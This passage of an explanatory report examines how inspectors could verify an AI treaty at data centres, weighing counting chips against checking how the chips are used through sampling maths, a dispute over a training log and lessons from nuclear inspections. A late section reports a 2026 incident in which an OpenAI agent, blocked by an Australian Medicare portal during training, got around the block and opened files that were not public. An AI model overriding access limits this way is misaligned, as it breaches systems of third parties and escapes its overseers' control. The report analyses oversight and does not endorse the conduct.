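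Some discrepancies between the register and the chips on site will be innocent, because broken chips get replaced. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At the invented site, that would be 450 chips a year. A sample of 300 would have a 74 per cent chance of including at least one replaced chip if the register were a year out of date, and an 11 per cent chance if it were a month out of date. Inspectors need a current register and the repair records, or they will spend much of their nine hours asking about routine replacements.

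A sample of this size is also much better for detecting a problem than for measuring its extent. If three of the 300 chips differ, the best estimate for the whole site is 1,000 differing chips, but anything from about 200 to 2,900 is plausible.

### Whether two minutes is realistic

Two minutes may be enough to find a chip and read its label, but labels can be false. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

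Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of the company's representatives, look for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. They suggest using serial numbers to screen chips and a cryptographic test to confirm their identity. The cryptographic test, which uses a key built into the chip, is stronger but takes longer and requires the chip to be powered on.

If a proper check took 20 minutes, one pair would check only 27 chips in nine hours and would have a 24 per cent chance of finding a 1 per cent discrepancy. Shavit expects one inspector to verify at least 1,000 chips a year, including searching for tampering and reading each chip's activity log. At that rate, with 220 working days in a year, 300 chips would take up to 66 inspector-days, about six times the average for an OCPF visit in 2017. His figure is a rough minimum for a year's work rather than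 a measurement of one visit, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumption of two minutes per check.

A sample from the register also cannot reveal chips that the operator never registered. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests that inspectors count the chips in each server room, check other rooms for hidden ones and watch the exits so that nobody moves chips ahead of them. Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing the site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. This would work best for large discrepancies. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the declared chips would draw 100 megawatts and 1,000 hidden ones would add only one megawatt, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide.

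### A request for one training log

The team starts its clock at 10 am on Monday. At 2 pm, an inspector enters a hall with 8,000 chips. The operator said in its briefing that these chips run finished models for customers, but fast network cables link all of them, an arrangement more typical of training. An engineer says the hall was used for one training run in May, well below the reporting threshold. The inspector asks for the log, which would show which chips were used, for how long and what they computed. The escort replies that the mandate covers hardware only.

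The chemical rules let an escort object to questions put to staff, but that procedure doesn't cover requests for records. The team leader therefore asks the engineer instead how many chips the run used, for how many hours, and whether any other site took part. The escort objects again, and the leader explains that the answer would show whether the operator should have reported the run. The escort still refuses, so at 3 pm the leader submits the question in writing.

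The reply arrives at 9 am on Tuesday, an hour before the team's time runs out. It says that the 8,000 chips ran throughout May and that no other site took part. The inspectors can work out what this implies:

8,000 chips × 31 days × 24 hours = about 6 million chip-hours

At 10^15 calculations a second per chip, a reportable run needs about 28 million chip-hours. If the reply is true, the run in May therefore used at most about a fifth of the threshold.

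The cables are another ambiguity that the host must clear up before the inspection ends. If the mandate covers only hardware, it might be enough to show that the operator bought the cables for the May run and has declared all the chips they connect. If the mandate also covers use, it remains unclear whether the run was reportable, and the operator is unlikely to settle that without supporting evidence.

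The two sides could compromise on managed access. The operator could print the start and end times and the serial numbers from the log, and black out everything about the model. The inspectors could compare these with the hall's electricity meter, which should show about 6,000 megawatt-hours for the month if the chips drew one kilowatt each. This would support the claim about the 8,000 chips without revealing any code, but it would not rule out a second data centre having worked on the same model.

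### Which mark would follow

If the operator releases nothing more, the inspectors list the log as a pending issue in their preliminary findings, or at least mention it in their account of the host's cooperation. How they treat it in the final report depends on the mandate.

| What the team finds | Hardware mandate | Mandate that includes use |
|---|---|---|
| A chip has been replaced, and repair records account for it | "Gather further information" | "Gather further information" |
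| Chips are missing and no record explains where they went | Uncertainty | Uncertainty |
| The host withholds the log of the May run | No mark; the report may mention the refusal | Uncertainty |
| The log shows a reportable run that the host did not report | No mark, unless the mandate lets the team report what it happens to see | IRFA |

Under the hardware mandate, the inspectors confirmed everything they came to verify, so they have no basis for recording an uncertainty. Under the wider mandate, they could not verify the use of 8,000 chips because the host withheld a record, which is one of the British guide's two causes of an uncertainty. The operator and the escort behaved identically in both cases, so the difference came from the mandate, which negotiators had chosen years before the visit.

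As with the missing invoices at the chemical plant, a host that withholds the log might get a worse mark than one that reveals an unreported run.

### The case for counting only

Inspectors with a hardware mandate need little information that anyone would want to steal. After checking 300 chips, they leave with 300 serial numbers and some notes on a building. A complete training record is much more valuable. Under Shavit's method, the company would have to account for its training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. A verifier who could read all of this would also have the finished model's weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fit on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive. Shavit expects companies to refuse such access, so he looks for ways to test the records without letting the verifier read them.

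Governments would probably also accept a narrow visit more readily. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Daley describes a spiral that can follow when a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials on the other side use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows.

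Another advantage of counting is that inspectors could start soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, classifies physical inspection as "currently deployable", while Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods in their report to need years of research.

However, Daley's own account shows that details about hardware can be sensitive. Inspectors who learn how many chips a country has and how the chips are connected could estimate how quickly it can expand its AI work and where its bottlenecks are. They might also find out which sites work for the military or intelligence agencies.

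But states have accepted comparable risks before. Baker notes that they allowed cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs, which other states could have used to enrich uranium. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, the host covered the objects on the front of a missile with soft material so that inspectors could count them without seeing their technical details. These examples make it harder to argue that no state would let inspectors near a valuable secret. The centrifuge comparison is imperfect, though, because stolen model weights are ready to use, while a state that learns a centrifuge design still has to build the machine.

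The most serious objection to only counting chips is that all 100,000 could be in the right place while carrying out a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart offer a partial solution, which is to restrict how the chips are connected. A treaty could require operators to divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model produces but not the much larger flow of data needed for efficient large-scale training. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing any code, and the 8,000 linked chips would have fallen under the hardware mandate from the start.

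### The case for checking use

The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning, train a new model in the afternoon, and do unrelated work such as climate modelling. Shavit says there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model. An operator can also change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. If a treaty restricts training, its supporters can reasonably say that inspectors should check for it.

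*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sets out a demanding version of this view. Every covered chip would be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. Cameras, power and network measurements, mechanisms on the chips and re-runs of declared work would show what the chips were doing. If doubts remained, the operator would have to switch the hardware off. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the same rule and requires continual checks that the hardware stays off.

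A rule like this would put pressure on the host in the dispute over the log. The chemical rules let the host leave the question open and explain itself later, but under the draft treaty it could lose the use of 8,000 chips until it answered.

However, Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether their system is technically feasible, leaving aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would give a government reason to keep inspectors away from the logs. Even the draft treaty allows foreign inspectors less physical access at more sensitive facilities, if technical checks make up for it.

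The argument about software also counts against broad visits, because an operator could change the software once the inspectors leave. It is an argument for continuous monitoring. Inspectors on a broad visit can check past activity, but only if they have time to read the records and the operator has kept them honestly.

Time is a serious problem here. The site's chips can provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and a reportable run needs 28 million. To rule out such a run, the inspectors would have to account for almost 97 per cent of the year's chip-hours, and the log of the May run covers less than 1 per cent. An OCPF team can check a year of records in nine hours partly because it needs only a rough production total, whereas inspectors at the data centre would have to establish what each large job was.

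Nuclear inspections also suggest that such a check would take much longer than a day. According to Baker, a full inventory check at a large facility by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks civilian nuclear material, can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. With ten inspectors, that is 70 to 140 inspector-days, compared with about 21 for a Schedule 2 visit. Checking a training log properly can also take a lot of computing. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and small differences between machines might still prevent an exact match, so Shavit looks for ways to test whether a record is genuine with less computing.

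His own scheme would save inspectors most of this work on site. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip would record a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the company would have to produce a training record that matched each one. He calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 H100s, 771 checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 2 × 10^25 calculations within a month of its end. A run of about 2.5 × 10^26 calculations would need 60 checks a year for the same chance.

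Five chips a month is far fewer than the 300 in the count, but the fingerprints show something about how the chips were used, which serial numbers don't. However, the scheme depends on chips with trustworthy logging software and on a way to test the company's records without exposing them. Shavit also accepts that some chips would have to be exempt at first, and a prohibited run could use those.

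### Starting narrow and widening the visit

A graduated design would limit routine visits to counting chips but allow a wider visit if something remained unresolved. At the invented site, for example, an uncertainty about missing chips could entitle the inspectors to return within ten days with a mandate that also covers how the chips are used. Most operators would then never have to show inspectors their logs.

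Several writers favour a similar approach. Avellar and Grunewald would continuously check chip locations remotely, add video inspections, and reserve site visits for high-risk exports and anomalies. Daley would have the parties agree on graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. Baker recommends starting with a limited system because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's first system was incomplete and covered only research and experimental reactors. In the 1990s, the system improved fastest where the agency already had precedents and legal authority for the changes.

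Baker also supplies the best evidence against relying on a second stage. The IAEA can request special inspections beyond its routine ones, but states widely regard them as appropriate only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. It rarely uses them, and it did not carry one out in Syria after Israel bombed a building suspected in news reports of containing a reactor. Challenge inspections under the chemical treaty have not been used at all. A mark that triggered the wider visit automatically would avoid this problem, but it would give escorts more reason to dispute the mark and team leaders more reason not to make it.

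The dispute over the log also exposes a gap in the design. Under a hardware mandate, the host can refuse to show the log without getting a mark, so the wider visit never happens. The trigger would work for missing chips but not for suspicious use, even though suspicious use is the reason for having a wider visit. To close the gap, the treaty would have to let inspectors mark a specific observation, such as the cables, even if the question it raised was outside their routine mandate.

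### When problems come to light late

A visit can only reveal what someone on site knows or what the inspectors can find in the time they have. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while the company was training its models to answer questions about health data and spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal blocked the agent's request for information, but the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public.

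Documents released by the Australian government contain the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
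| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company for the delay in telling his government. He also wanted the investigation to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

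If inspectors had visited the relevant data centre on 29 June, ten days after the breach, counting the chips would have revealed nothing because none had moved. A mandate that also covered how the chips were used would probably have been no better. Inspectors who read 1,000 random records out of a billion would have had a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one. OpenAI needed its own staff, its own tools and perhaps several weeks to find it.

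On a visit in late August, however, an inspector with the wider mandate could have asked the security team whether it had recorded any unauthorised access since the spring. The answer would have taken minutes and, if staff had been honest, might have reached the Australian government about two weeks sooner. Under a hardware mandate, an escort could have objected to the question.

The incident was not a secret training run, so it is only indirect evidence about treaty violations. In an example Baker gives of a violation, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. Baker thinks the United States probably discovered the violation before it gave Russia a substantial advantage, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. A state that had secretly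 trained a model could copy it much faster than it could build missiles, so a similar delay would be more dangerous.

Late discovery also affects what a second visit could achieve. If the treaty required operators to keep their logs for a year, inspectors who learned of the Medicare breach in September could still check the records from 19 June. If operators could delete logs after 30 days, even a wider mandate would come too late for inspectors to see those records, although they could still count the chips as easily as before.
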